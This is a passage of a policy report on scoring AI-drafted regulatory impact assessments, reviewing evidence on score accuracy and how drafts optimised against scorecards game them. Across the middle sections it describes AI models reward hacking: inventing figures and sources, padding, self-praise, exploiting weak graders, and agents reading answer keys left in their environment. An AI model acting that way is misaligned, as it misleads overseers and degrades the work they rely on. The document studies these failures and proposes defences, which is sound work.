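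OMB acknowledged that its 47 rules were a convenience sample and less than 10% of the major rules from the period. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, add that only five of the 18 EPA rules in OMB's sample were economically significant and that 13 of the 18 came from a single unpublished study. They relied instead on 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 significant EPA rules. For nearly 70% of these rules, companies complied in a substantially different way than EPA had expected. Other errors came from a wrong baseline, reliance on engineering models, and new technology. Only a few of the studies provided information about a rule's total cost.

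Resources for the Future's *Retrospective Analysis of Environmental Regulations* reports that measurements of real outcomes are still rare. It summarises seven newer ones, some of which found kinds of benefit that the original assessments had missed.

None of the accuracy studies cited here links the size of an error to a quality score, so they can't show whether a high-scoring assessment forecasts better than a low-scoring one. The closest evidence is a comparison over time by Harrington and colleagues. They found that agencies had overestimated total costs for all five federal rules from before 1981, when Reagan made full assessments compulsory, but for only five of the 11 later rules with a clear result. This may mean that compulsory analysis helps, but the samples are tiny and the rules differed in other ways. Forecasts of unit costs showed no clear improvement.

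Some parts of a scorecard would probably predict accuracy. If companies often comply in unexpected ways, an assessment that accounts for their behaviour should forecast costs better. A grader could therefore reasonably focus more on the Report Card's sub-question about costs from changes in behaviour than on the total. Few of Ellig's rules did well on that sub-question. But even an excellent assessment will sometimes be badly wrong, because no analyst can foresee every invention.

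### What does predict a rule's net benefits

If analysis leads agencies to better rules, rules with fuller assessments should have higher net benefits. In *The triumph of regulatory politics* (2012), Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall, who had both worked at OIRA, tested this on 109 economically significant rules issued between 2000 and 2009. They supported cost-benefit analysis and were disappointed to find little correlation between the amount of information in an analysis and the rule's net benefits.

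Politics predicted a rule's forecast net benefits better than the amount of information in its assessment did. The study treated a rule as political if it attracted many comments or if an administration issued it in its last six months. *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a 2012 summary in The Regulatory Review, reports that 30 of the 44 political rules had net benefits below the median, while 17 of the other 25 were above it. By these figures, a grader could learn more about forecast net benefits from the number of comments on a rule than from how much information its assessment contains.

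The net benefits in this study are the agencies' own forecasts, however, and are often too optimistic. An honest analyst who discovers a hidden cost makes the assessment more informative and the net benefit smaller, while a careless one who overstates the benefits does the reverse. Better analysis could therefore improve the real results of rules without producing a correlation between the quality of the analysis and the forecast net benefits. Rules with forecast net benefits between zero and $100 million had less informative analyses than rules with larger net benefits or with net costs, which suggests that forecasts did respond to pressure. Shapiro and Morrall suspect that some agencies skimped on analysis to get net benefits above zero.

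Review by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) doesn't seem to have been a strong predictor of cost-effectiveness either. Harrington and Morgenstern describe a study by Scott Farrow of 69 proposed health and safety rules, seven of which OMB rejected. The rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than the others, and rules didn't become more cost-effective during review. With only seven rejections, one unusual rule could have changed the result. The study also leaves out any bad proposals that agencies never submitted because they expected OMB to reject them.

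### Why the evidence may not carry over to AI drafts

All of these studies concern assessments that people wrote, so any link they show between a score and a result depended on how people produced the documents. An agency that wanted a good assessment had to pay for economists, data and time, which improved the analysis and raised the score. Harrington and Morgenstern note that the EPA generally spends more on assessments of rules with larger expected costs or benefits, and that bigger budgets arguably buy better work. A language model can raise the score without any of this, so the link may disappear. This causal argument still needs testing.

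Suppose some of an assessment's points come from analysis and the rest from presentation, such as complete headings and a tidy list of alternatives. A human draft that scores 14 might get 10 points for analysis and 4 for presentation. An AI draft might also score 14, but with only 6 points for analysis and 8 for presentation, which a model can produce with almost no effort. Anyone who compared only the total scores would overrate the AI draft.

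The score might still rank AI drafts correctly against one another. If every AI draft gets the same 8 points for presentation, any difference between two drafts' scores must come from the analysis, so AI would remove some noise from the comparison. But this only works if graders catch invented sources, which can otherwise earn points for analysis as well.

The court result fits better with judges reading the analysis when the agency relies on it than with careful agencies writing good assessments and also doing everything else well, such as answering comments and reading the statute. General carefulness should also have helped the rules without an explanation, but their scores made no difference. If carefulness did explain the result, improving the assessment alone with AI wouldn't help a rule survive. If judges do read the analysis, a sound AI-written assessment might help in court just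 as a human one would, but a merely polished one would face opponents who are paid to find its errors.

Even so, the 3.7-point figure shouldn't be applied to AI drafts. Carrigan and colleagues assumed that an agency would explain its use of the analysis at length only if it had really relied on it. That was reasonable when somebody had to write the explanation, but a model can now add a specific and convincing explanation to any assessment, even one that nobody at the agency has read. Analysis probably had some influence on the 53 rules with an explanation, but it might have had none on many of the rules in an equivalent group of AI drafts.

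### Testing whether scores work for AI drafts

A proper study would score human and AI drafts before anyone knew the results, with graders who didn't know who had written what. It would then measure how far each forecast missed. The researchers could fit

|ln(F / A)| = a + b·S + c·M + d·S·M

where F is the forecast, A is the actual figure, S is the score, and M is 1 for an AI draft and 0 for a human one. The logarithm treats a forecast of double the true cost as being as bad as a forecast of half. If b is negative, higher-scoring human drafts forecast better. For AI drafts, the corresponding number is b + d. If that is close to zero while b is clearly negative, the score works for human drafts but is no guide to the accuracy of AI ones.

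The study should also record how many hours experts spent on each draft and what data the model received. If high-scoring AI drafts make accurate forecasts only when staff supplied real data, the data explains the accuracy, and a grader should ask about the data directly. Staff should log each change to the rule and the finding that prompted it, so the researchers don't have to rely on the agency's explanation.

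Total costs and benefits take years to appear, but some forecasts can be checked earlier. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) divides compliance costs into the methods companies choose, the prices they pay for permits and other inputs, the cost per unit, and the total. Within a year or two, researchers could see whether railways had bought the expected type of brake and what they had paid for it. To measure benefits, researchers need to compare the results with what would have happened without the rule, for example by following similar railways that it doesn't cover. The "actual" figure is therefore also an estimate, and the study should give its margin of error.

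Court rulings are too rare to be the main test. At the rate in the Report Card sample, researchers would need about 550 rules to observe 100 losses in court. The sample of 126 rules took six years to build up, so 550 would take about 26 years. A study that uses rulings should separate rules that nobody challenged from rules that courts upheld, and should record whether each loss was related to the economic analysis.

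Researchers could run a quicker test on old rules. They could give a model only the data that the EPA had when it wrote one of the 13 rules that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, ask for an assessment, score the assessment, and compare its forecasts with the known results. But those results are probably in the model's training data, and it may "predict" that companies would find a cheaper way to comply for that reason. Rules whose results came out after the model's training ended would be a fairer test, although there are far fewer of them.

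The rules scored in the Report Card are now old enough to study. Linking their scores to measured costs and benefits would provide the human comparison that Harrington and Morgenstern proposed in 2004. For new rules, agencies would have to plan the measurement in advance. The Federal Reserve (2025) notes that OMB has long encouraged this, and OIRA advised agencies in 2017 to design rules with later evaluation in mind. For the brake rule, that means counting derailments and recording which trains already have the new brakes before the rule takes effect, because nobody can reliably reconstruct that baseline afterwards.

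## What happens when drafts are optimised against the scorecard

The agencies behind the Report Card's 130 rules were writing for the White House, the courts and the public, and probably gave little thought to how a research centre would score them. An agency that drafts with AI can optimise its drafts for the score. Staff can ask a model for many drafts and keep the one that scores highest, or repeatedly have the model revise a draft using the grader's comments. A developer can also train the model on scores, so that it writes high-scoring drafts from the start.

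All of these methods usually raise the score. Some of the increase may reflect real improvement, and some may come from specification gaming, in which a draft meets the letter of the criteria without achieving their purpose. Gaming can happen without anyone intending it, since an official who requests 100 drafts and forwards the best-scoring one may see this as taking extra care.

### Keeping the best of many drafts

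Suppose that a draft's score has two parts:

score = quality + gaming

Suppose a draft's score is the sum of its quality and its gaming, where gaming covers everything that earns points without improving the analysis, including padding, confident wording and mistakes by the grader. Suppose also that quality and gaming vary independently from draft to draft, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The best of 100 drafts scores on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 3.5 points more than a typical draft, and half of that gain comes from quality and half from gaming.

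If gaming has twice the standard deviation of quality, it has four times the variance, so only a fifth of the winning draft's gain in score comes from better quality. The winner now scores 5.6 points above average, a larger gain than before, but its quality is only 1.1 points above average, a smaller gain than before.

Gaming can also do harm, since padding may hide a warning and an invented study may mislead a minister. The last column of the table shows the results if each point of gaming lowers a draft's quality by half a point and the grader doesn't notice.

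| Spread of gaming | Drafts | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in quality if gaming does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as quality | 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Same as quality | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Twice that of quality | 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Twice that of quality | 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |

In the bottom row, the draft with the biggest gain in score is worse than one picked at random. That row may be the realistic one for impact assessments. If 100 drafts start from the same data and instructions, their analysis will be similar and they will differ mostly in wording and presentation.

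The bell curve leaves out rare tricks that earn a lot of points. Suppose the score is otherwise accurate, but one draft in 100 cites an invented study so convincing that it adds 10 points. The chance that at least one draft cites the study is 10% with 10 drafts and 63% with 100. Whenever this happens, a draft citing it wins, however poor the rest of that draft is. Going from 10 drafts to 100 raises the average gain in score from about 2 points to about 7, but lowers the average gain in quality from about 1.4 points to about 1.1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that this kind of selection suffers from gaming once the number of drafts is large.

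Some scoring errors are harmless. A grader that adds the same amount to every draft still ranks them correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Selecting the top-scoring draft from a batch also has a built-in limit, because it can only return a draft that the model would have written anyway. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far the winners differ from ordinary drafts, can't exceed ln n − (n − 1)/n for batches of n drafts, which is 3.6 for 100 drafts and only 5.9 for 1,000. A trick that appears in one draft in 10,000 can appear in at most 1% of the winners from batches of 100. Training has no such fixed limit and can make a very rare trick common.

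Experiments have found real gains from selection. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI graders picked the best of several answers to medical and science questions, and a stronger model then scored the winners. On average, the winners beat a single answer by 7.8 points out of 100 when the grader chose from four answers, and by 17.2 points when it chose from 40. The second gain is 2.2 times the first, close to the 2.1 expected from a bell curve. But the stronger model applied the same criteria as the graders, so it would have missed any fault those criteria didn't cover.

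Choosing piece by piece was less reliable. When the graders scored half-finished science answers and kept the most promising ones, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, scored lower than when it answered the question directly. An agency that picked the best version of each chapter in turn might have the same problem, because a strong opening doesn't guarantee that the rest of the analysis will be sound. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a larger pool of candidate actions led the system to favour ones with over-optimistic scores.

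### Revising on the grader's comments

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested revision on 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model graded the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, and a second copy rewrote it. Three human readers scored each version by the same criteria, and no reader saw two versions of the same essay.

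When GPT-3.5 both wrote and graded the essays, its scores climbed well above those from human readers, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or later declined. Another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one version at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so poor judgement alone doesn't explain the inflation. It appeared when the writer and the grader shared the same history of drafts and comments. The inflation was milder with GPT-4, whose later essays improved according to the human readers.

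Revision can also change the standing instructions that a model follows for every document. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), which covers systems for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review, describes a working system in which software rewrote the instructions to raise scores from an AI grader. The share of explanations that the grader accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly because the model had picked up words the grader tended to reward. The share of reported defects that were real did not change. The paper also describes some AI agents that passed every test by reading answer keys left in their computing environment, although their true pass rate was 68%.

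Two systems that revise research papers had better results. *AppliedScientist* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer's average score for 30 papers by human authors rose from 5.37 to 6.53 over successive revisions. A separate AI reviewer from Stanford also rated the revised papers higher, which is some evidence that the gains did not come from gaming the first reviewer. *HLER* (2026) describes a similar loop for economics papers, which are the closest of these texts to an impact assessment. Average scores in 12 runs rose from 4.8 to 6.3, though no outside reviewer checked the scores. Clarity rose by 2.1 points and the credibility of the method by 1.4, but novelty rose by only 0.3.

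The difference may come from what the systems could do between drafts. The essay writer could only change words, while AppliedScientist could search the literature, run code and design new experiments. In HLER, the most common first request was for more robustness checks, which means repeating an analysis under different assumptions. When a grader complains that an impact assessment has no evidence for its cost figures, a model with access to company accounts can find some, but a model without that access can only make the figures sound better supported.

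### Giving the model the scorecard

An agency may not need a revision loop to optimise a draft against a scorecard, because most scorecards are public and anyone can paste one into the model's instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a side test in their study of AI graders. On medical questions, its answers earned 25% of the available credit with only the question in the prompt and 75% with the grading criteria added. On science questions, the score rose from 30% to 65%. These gains were larger than any the model achieved through training without the criteria in the prompt.

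Much of the gain probably came from copying. About half the weight in those criteria went to specific facts the answer had to state, so the list contained many of the answers. The Report Card requires evidence that a rule will work but doesn't supply it, so pasting the Report Card into the instructions should help a model less. It would still give the model the exact headings and phrases a grader will look for.

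When scoring criteria reward something the evidence can't provide, a model that has seen them can score well by making it up. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave models a set of documents and a question that the documents couldn't settle. One question asked for a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents reported no trials of the drug for preventing infection, but the criteria, written by a Claude model, gave full credit for an answer of 0.0% on that point. A second model wrote an answer to fit the criteria, claimed 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer explaining that the documents gave no basis for a figure scored 36. Impact assessment scorecards that give points for money values create the same incentive to make up figures.

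Eleven models wrote criteria for 150 questions that the evidence couldn't settle. Depending on the model, a dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of the questions. Claude Opus 5's criteria had the lowest rate, so newer models reduce the problem but haven't removed it. The exact rates are uncertain, because the rate for one set of 45 questions ranged from 33% to 76% when Qin and colleagues changed only the procedure for deciding which answers were dishonest.

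### Training a model on scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and software adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with thousands of medical and science questions, each with its own weighted list of criteria. The score that drove the training was

R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ |w|

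where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Σ₊ adds up the desirable features, which have positive weights. Σ₋ adds up the faults, which have negative weights and earn credit when they are absent. R runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a scorecard gives a weight of 5 to stating total costs, 3 to stating total benefits and −2 to citing a study that doesn't exist. An honest draft with no benefit estimate scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7, because it gets 2 points for not citing an invented study. If the model adds a benefit figure from an invented study, the draft scores (5 + 3)/10, or 0.8. Training on this score would teach the model to invent studies even if the grader caught every one. In the experiments all the weights were positive, so the lists dealt with faults only through criteria such as containing no incorrect statements.

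In each field, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers but did not influence the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

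| Training grader | Field | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the new credit in medicine was for things the panel agreed were missing from the answers. These rates are probably too low, because a credit counted as correct if even one panel member approved it. Versions of Qwen2.5 with two and four times as many parameters gave better answers overall, but their exploitation rates in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

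The damage also showed up on an outside test, HealthBench, which is a set of medical questions with criteria written by doctors. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 while its training score kept rising. (The paper says it lost a quarter of its gain, but the paper's own figures give about a fifth.) The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. A department that watched only the training score would have had no reason to stop at step 200.

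### How the graders went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The table gives an example of each, using the freight train rule.

| Error | Share | What the criterion asks for | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Costs and benefits of each alternative | Costs of each alternative, with no benefits |
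| Crediting something unstated | 34.6% | An explanation of why railways don't already fit the brakes | A description of derailments, from which the grader guesses the reason |
| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | Evidence that the brakes prevent derailments | Evidence that derailments are expensive |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. The model produced more answers of the sort that graders misread, rather than discovering new kinds of trick.

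Many criteria in impact assessment scorecards combine several demands, which makes the first kind of error easy to make. A department can prevent some of these errors by splitting each criterion into parts. Errors of the third kind are harder to prevent because the grader has to understand the subject well enough to see that a study of one thing doesn't establish a claim about another. The catfish assessment's use of chicken data shows that people make this mistake too.

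### A higher score for a worse answer

The most important result came from the strong grader, a panel of three models. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel pairs of answers to 500 medical questions, one from the original model and one from the model after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it applied the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. The grading was mostly accurate, so the problem was largely in the criteria.

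Without the criteria, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Most of the criteria were presence-based, meaning that an answer met them by containing something. These carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which an answer met by avoiding a fault, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to any answer without knowing more medicine. These rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

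Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers made more claims, and so more false ones, but individual claims were no more likely to be false in answers that met more of the presence-based criteria. If an impact assessment triples in length and its error rate stays the same, a reviewer has three times as many errors to find.

The panel without the criteria was not entirely neutral, because it had instructions to mark down padding and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. The experiment therefore compared two views of what makes a good answer. Someone who values completeness above all might prefer the criteria, but few readers would want the lower factual correctness. The researchers don't claim that the balance of the criteria caused the decline, because they didn't retrain the model with more weight on faults. The overall rating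 fell less in other tests, from 4.64 to 4.41 on HealthBench questions and by 0.31 after training with the strong grader on science questions.

Existing scorecards for impact assessments, from Hahn and Dudley's six-question index to Danciu and colleagues' 35 indicators, also mostly check for what a document includes. New Zealand's request that reviewers point out unnecessary content is one of the few criteria in use that check for what a document should leave out. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the gap this leaves. If the only criterion is that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

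### Which tricks a model learns first

Researchers usually can't tell how much of a rising score is gaming, because they don't know the true quality of each answer. Wang and colleagues got around this by deliberately adding a flaw to the scoring. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary AI grader's score whenever the answer had a particular irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a set format. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the combined score and tracked the ordinary score separately.

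The model learned to collect the bonus in six of the eight experiments. In those six, the combined score kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The bonus for self-praise did the most harm. Training with it lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bonus raised the score to 47.4. The researchers think the model failed to learn to collect the bonus in the other two experiments because the rewarded feature was so rare that the model needed more time to come across it.

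Gaming began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started earlier for features that good answers already tended to have, because training on real quality made those features more common too. The same could happen with citations in impact assessments. Good assessments cite more sources, so a model would learn early to cite many sources, and might then keep adding citations after it had run out of real ones.

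A model can learn to praise its own work even when no one has planted a bonus for doing so. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a trained model earned points by claiming that its answers were correct. It scored 0.83 with the original grading instructions and 0.42 after the researchers told the grader to give no credit for such claims. At one stage of training, all eight answers received full marks on 41% of the questions, so the score could no longer separate good answers from bad ones on those questions. The equivalent in an impact assessment would be a sentence such as "This analysis fully complies with Circular A-4," which a grader should ignore.

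More accurate grading doesn't always produce a better model either. Zhang and colleagues found that training on ratings from 0 to 10 beat training on yes/no answers in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings were no more accurate overall. Ratings produced fewer ties, so the model had more differences to learn from. This is some support for graded scorecards like the Report Card, at least for training.

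### How far this applies to impact assessments

No published experiment appears to have optimised impact assessments against a scorecard. Running one would not be difficult, because the criteria are public and, as Fourie and colleagues judge, drafting is perhaps what language models currently do best in policymaking. Researchers could have a model write 100 assessments of one proposed rule, score them, and ask experts who haven't seen the scores to compare the highest-scoring assessment with one picked at random. If the experts had no preference, the extra points would have come from gaming the scorecard.

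Most of the training experiments used models far smaller than those a government department can now buy, and AI judges rather than people decided which answers were good. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so chance may have affected the exact figures. Pan and colleagues' results with GPT-4 suggest that better models game the grader less when they revise. But the larger Qwen models were just as prone as the smaller ones to exploit a weak grader, and in Qin and colleagues' study, strong recent models still wrote criteria that could be exploited.

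Impact assessments may be easier to game than answers to medical questions. A medical answer is a page or two long and a doctor can check it against established knowledge, but an assessment may run to hundreds of pages and its forecasts may take years to test. The Report Card could make gaming harder because it scores how well an agency did something as well as whether it did it. Experienced human graders could also make it harder by asking for the data behind a figure.

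An agency could also end up with a model that games scorecards even if it never trains one itself. Zhang and colleagues describe training on criteria as increasingly common in research. If companies train their commercial models this way, a model may already tend towards completeness, disclaimers and length when an agency first uses it for an impact assessment.

### How agencies already avoid review

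People were gaming regulatory review long before language models existed. A US rule needs a full assessment if its estimated effect reaches $100 million, which gives agencies a reason to keep the estimate below that. The proposed brake rule would bring $125 million a year in benefits. If the department split it into one rule for trains that carry chemicals, with $50 million in benefits, and another for all other trains, with $75 million, neither would reach the threshold.

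In *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA*, Mendelson and Wiener (2014) list ways an agency might avoid review, including splitting a rule, understating its effects, or issuing a guidance document instead. They argue that some of these tactics are less likely than critics had claimed, because agencies deal with OIRA repeatedly and can expect it to respond. The likelihood of a tactic depends heavily on how easily OIRA can detect it. *Evaluating Responses to Agency Evasion of OIRA* (2014) found it unclear whether evasion was widespread and called for more evidence.

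There is better evidence for a related kind of avoidance. *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures* (Raso, 2015) found that agencies used legal exemptions to skip steps such as public comment more often when a lawsuit was less likely. Where the threat was low, they skipped the procedures for more than 90% of rules. Many of those exemptions were probably proper, since small technical rules attract few lawsuits and often need no public comment. The pattern still suggests that agencies respond to the chance that someone will hold them to the procedures, and undisclosed AI drafting lowers that chance.

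Agencies can also make their rules harder to review. Nou's *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* lists the quality of the cost-benefit analysis and the timing of a rule among the ways to do this. A long, intricate assessment takes reviewers more time to check, and until recently it also took the agency more time to write. With a language model, the agency can add 200 pages in an afternoon, while OIRA's small staff still has to read them.

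An official who splits a rule in two knows why, and may have to explain the decision to a colleague, a reporter or a judge. When an AI drafts the rule, there may be nobody who can explain a choice like that. The model may have learned during training to pad its answers, the software may have picked the longest of 100 drafts, and the official who signed the assessment may have seen only that it scored well.

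## Setting up a grading procedure that is harder to game

Each kind of check misses some faults, so a grading office needs several that miss different ones. The table lists eight steps in the order an office would take them. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on impact assessments, and the costs are rough guesses for a 150-page document.

| Step | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
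|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the purpose of the grade | A scorecard that doesn't suit the decision | Every fault in the draft | 2 hours |
| 2. Separate drafter from grader | Leniency towards one's own work | Errors that both sides share | A second team and a second model |
| 3. Set minimum scores | A serious gap behind a good average | Weak work just above the minimum | 2½ days |
| 4. Penalise faults | Padding, contradictions, invented sources | Whatever the draft leaves out | Half a day |
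| 5. Have someone judge without the scorecard | Problems that no criterion covers | Errors behind fluent writing | 1 day |
| 6. Trace a random sample of figures | Widespread unsupported figures | A single bad figure, most of the time | 2 days |
| 7. Record versions and prompts | Leading instructions, selection from many drafts | Decisions nobody wrote down | 1 hour |
| 8. Set a date and data for checking results | Wrong forecasts | Any fault in time to stop the rule | Several weeks, years later |

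The first seven steps take six or seven days of staff time, which would fit within the 30 days the US transport department allows for turning an idea into a draft ready for OIRA.

### Before the draft arrives

Before it sees a draft, the office should write down which decision the grade will inform and what will happen if the draft fails. If it waits, staff can pick whichever scorecard the draft does well on. New Zealand's approach is a good model. Under the Ministry for Regulation's *Quality Assurance of Regulatory Analysis Summaries Guidance Note*, which covers the document that replaced the country's Regulatory Impact Statement, a panel gives an independent view of how far ministers can rely on the analysis.

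The office should also decide which rules to grade. The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* announced an October 2026 proposal by Greg Leiserson to end cost-benefit requirements for tax and transfer rules, on the grounds that the requirements slow and distort the work. An office that accepts this argument should leave those rules ungraded rather than give them meaningless low scores.

The OECD recommends that the body overseeing assessments be independent of the one drafting the regulation. For AI-drafted rules, that means grading with different staff and a model from a different company. The grading model shouldn't be given the conversation that produced the draft, since shared history inflates scores. The office should limit resubmissions, because each round of comments gives the drafter another chance to tailor the draft to the grader.

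Keeping advice separate from grading is harder than it sounds. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) urges British departments to contact it before they finish an assessment, which saves rework. But a committee that advises on a draft and then rates it is partly grading its own advice. A larger office could give the two jobs to different people.

### Minimum scores and penalties

Under the 2025 guidance from Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, a single inadequate area is already enough to fail an assessment. The committee's April 2026 advice is softer, because a department in that position is only "likely" to get a red rating. An office that wants the rule to be binding should use the 2025 wording.

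A sensible minimum on the Report Card is 2 out of 5 on each of the four analysis criteria and on one or two of the hard sub-questions that require data. About a tenth of Ellig's 130 rules would probably have scored below that minimum on who bears the costs.

Minimum scores make disagreements between graders matter more. In the Mercatus Center's figures, when the first grader gave a criterion a 3, the second gave it a 0 or a 1 about 15% of the time. Suppose one grader gives a draft a 3 on six items, each with a minimum of 2. If disagreements on the items are independent, a second grader would fail the draft on at least one item more than 60% of the time. The office should therefore set few minimums and ask a third grader to settle any score that only one grader puts below the minimum.

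Most scorecards reward a draft for including things, a weakness that criteria penalising faults can offset. Useful criteria penalise citing a source that doesn't exist, counting a benefit twice, using different baselines in two chapters, and including pages that could be cut without loss. These criteria work only alongside the ordinary ones, because a blank draft would lose no points under them.

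The penalty has to be large enough. Suppose an invented figure earns g points if nobody notices and costs L points if somebody does, and the chance of detection is p. Inventing it pays on average unless

L > g(1 − p) / p

If the office traces a quarter of the figures, the chance p of catching an invented one is at most 0.25, so deterring an invention that gains one point takes a penalty of more than three points. That penalty deters only people who expect an audit. Software that picks the highest-scoring of 100 drafts before the audit will still pick the one with the invented figure, so an invented source should fail the draft outright.

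If a department states in its draft that no data exists and describes how it looked for some, the draft should score at least as well as one with an unsupported number.

### A reader without the scorecard

One experienced economist should read the assessment without the scorecard and, before seeing any scores, write down whether a minister could rely on it and which claim is weakest. If the scores are high and the economist objects, the office has to find out why. If the economist has found a real fault, the draft fails, and the office adds a criterion so that graders look for that fault next time.

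This reader may also be wrong. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* warns of automation bias, in which people defer to a model because its writing is polished and sounds authoritative. Asking the reader for the weakest claim helps, because they then have to look for one. So does giving them an older, human-written assessment of a similar rule for comparison.

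### Tracing a random sample

Tracing every figure to its source would take too long by hand, but a random sample can show whether unsupported figures are common. If an assessment has N figures and K of them are unsupported, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of the K is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 6 of 60 figures are unsupported and the office traces 15. The first bad figure escapes the sample with a chance of 45/60. If it does, the second escapes with a chance of 44/59, and so on:

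45/60 × 44/59 × 43/58 × 42/57 × 41/56 × 40/55 = 0.163

The sample therefore finds at least one unsupported figure about 84% of the time. The next table gives the chance for other cases.

| Unsupported figures out of 60 | 10 traced | 15 traced | 30 traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 43% | 59% | 88% |
| 6 | 68% | 84% | 99% |
| 12 | 91% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The office should trace every figure that could change the decision and sample from the rest. If nine of the 60 figures were unsupported, a random sample of 15 would still miss all nine about one time in 17. A single bad figure can reverse a decision, and a sample of that size would miss it three times out of four.

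The response to a bad figure matters as much as the sample size. A sample of 15 will include, on average, 1.5 of the six bad figures, so if the department corrects only those, 4.5 will remain. If the department resubmits the draft unchanged and the office draws a new sample each time, the draft has about an even chance of passing within four attempts. The office should therefore trace all 60 figures if it finds one that is unsupported. At an hour each, the other 45 would take more than a working week, though an AI grader could do the first pass where the sources are online.

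The office must draw the sample itself, after the department has submitted its final version. Otherwise the department can document the sampled figures and neglect the others.

### Records and later checks

The record should include the model's name and version, every prompt, the data the model received, the number of drafts it produced, and each draft's score. A score of 16 means less if it is the highest of 100 than if the model produced only one draft. Fourie and colleagues add that a named person should be accountable for each decision the model contributed to.

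The National Archives guidance that Graham reported does not require agencies to keep all of this, so the grading office should refuse to score a draft that arrives without a record. In the Bloomberg report that SEJ excerpts, former federal officials already warn that courts may overturn actions associated with AI, and an agency without a record will find it harder to show that its staff did the thinking. That risk is a reason to keep the record even though agency lawyers may object that opponents could use it in court.

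The last step is to set a date for comparing the forecasts with results. For the freight train rule, the department could commit to publishing after one year what railways paid per train, and after five years the number of derailments on trains with and without the new brakes. The OECD recommends planning data collection early and evaluating impacts where the original assessment no longer matches the final text. This mismatch is a particular risk when a model can rewrite a rule in minutes.

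Setting a review date achieves little by itself. The Regulatory Policy Committee complained in June 2026 that British reviews too often find a regulation working "not as well as it should" and that nothing then changes. The committee's blog, which includes *What can we learn from Europe about regulatory scrutiny?*, also mentions a backlog of such reviews. The plan should therefore name who will do the review and state what result would lead the department to amend or repeal the rule.

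### Countermeasures that researchers have tested

Machine-learning researchers have tested some defences against gaming, though not on impact assessments. The first is applied during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of each question's criteria, so a trick that satisfied one criterion didn't always raise an answer's score. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers to separate test questions.

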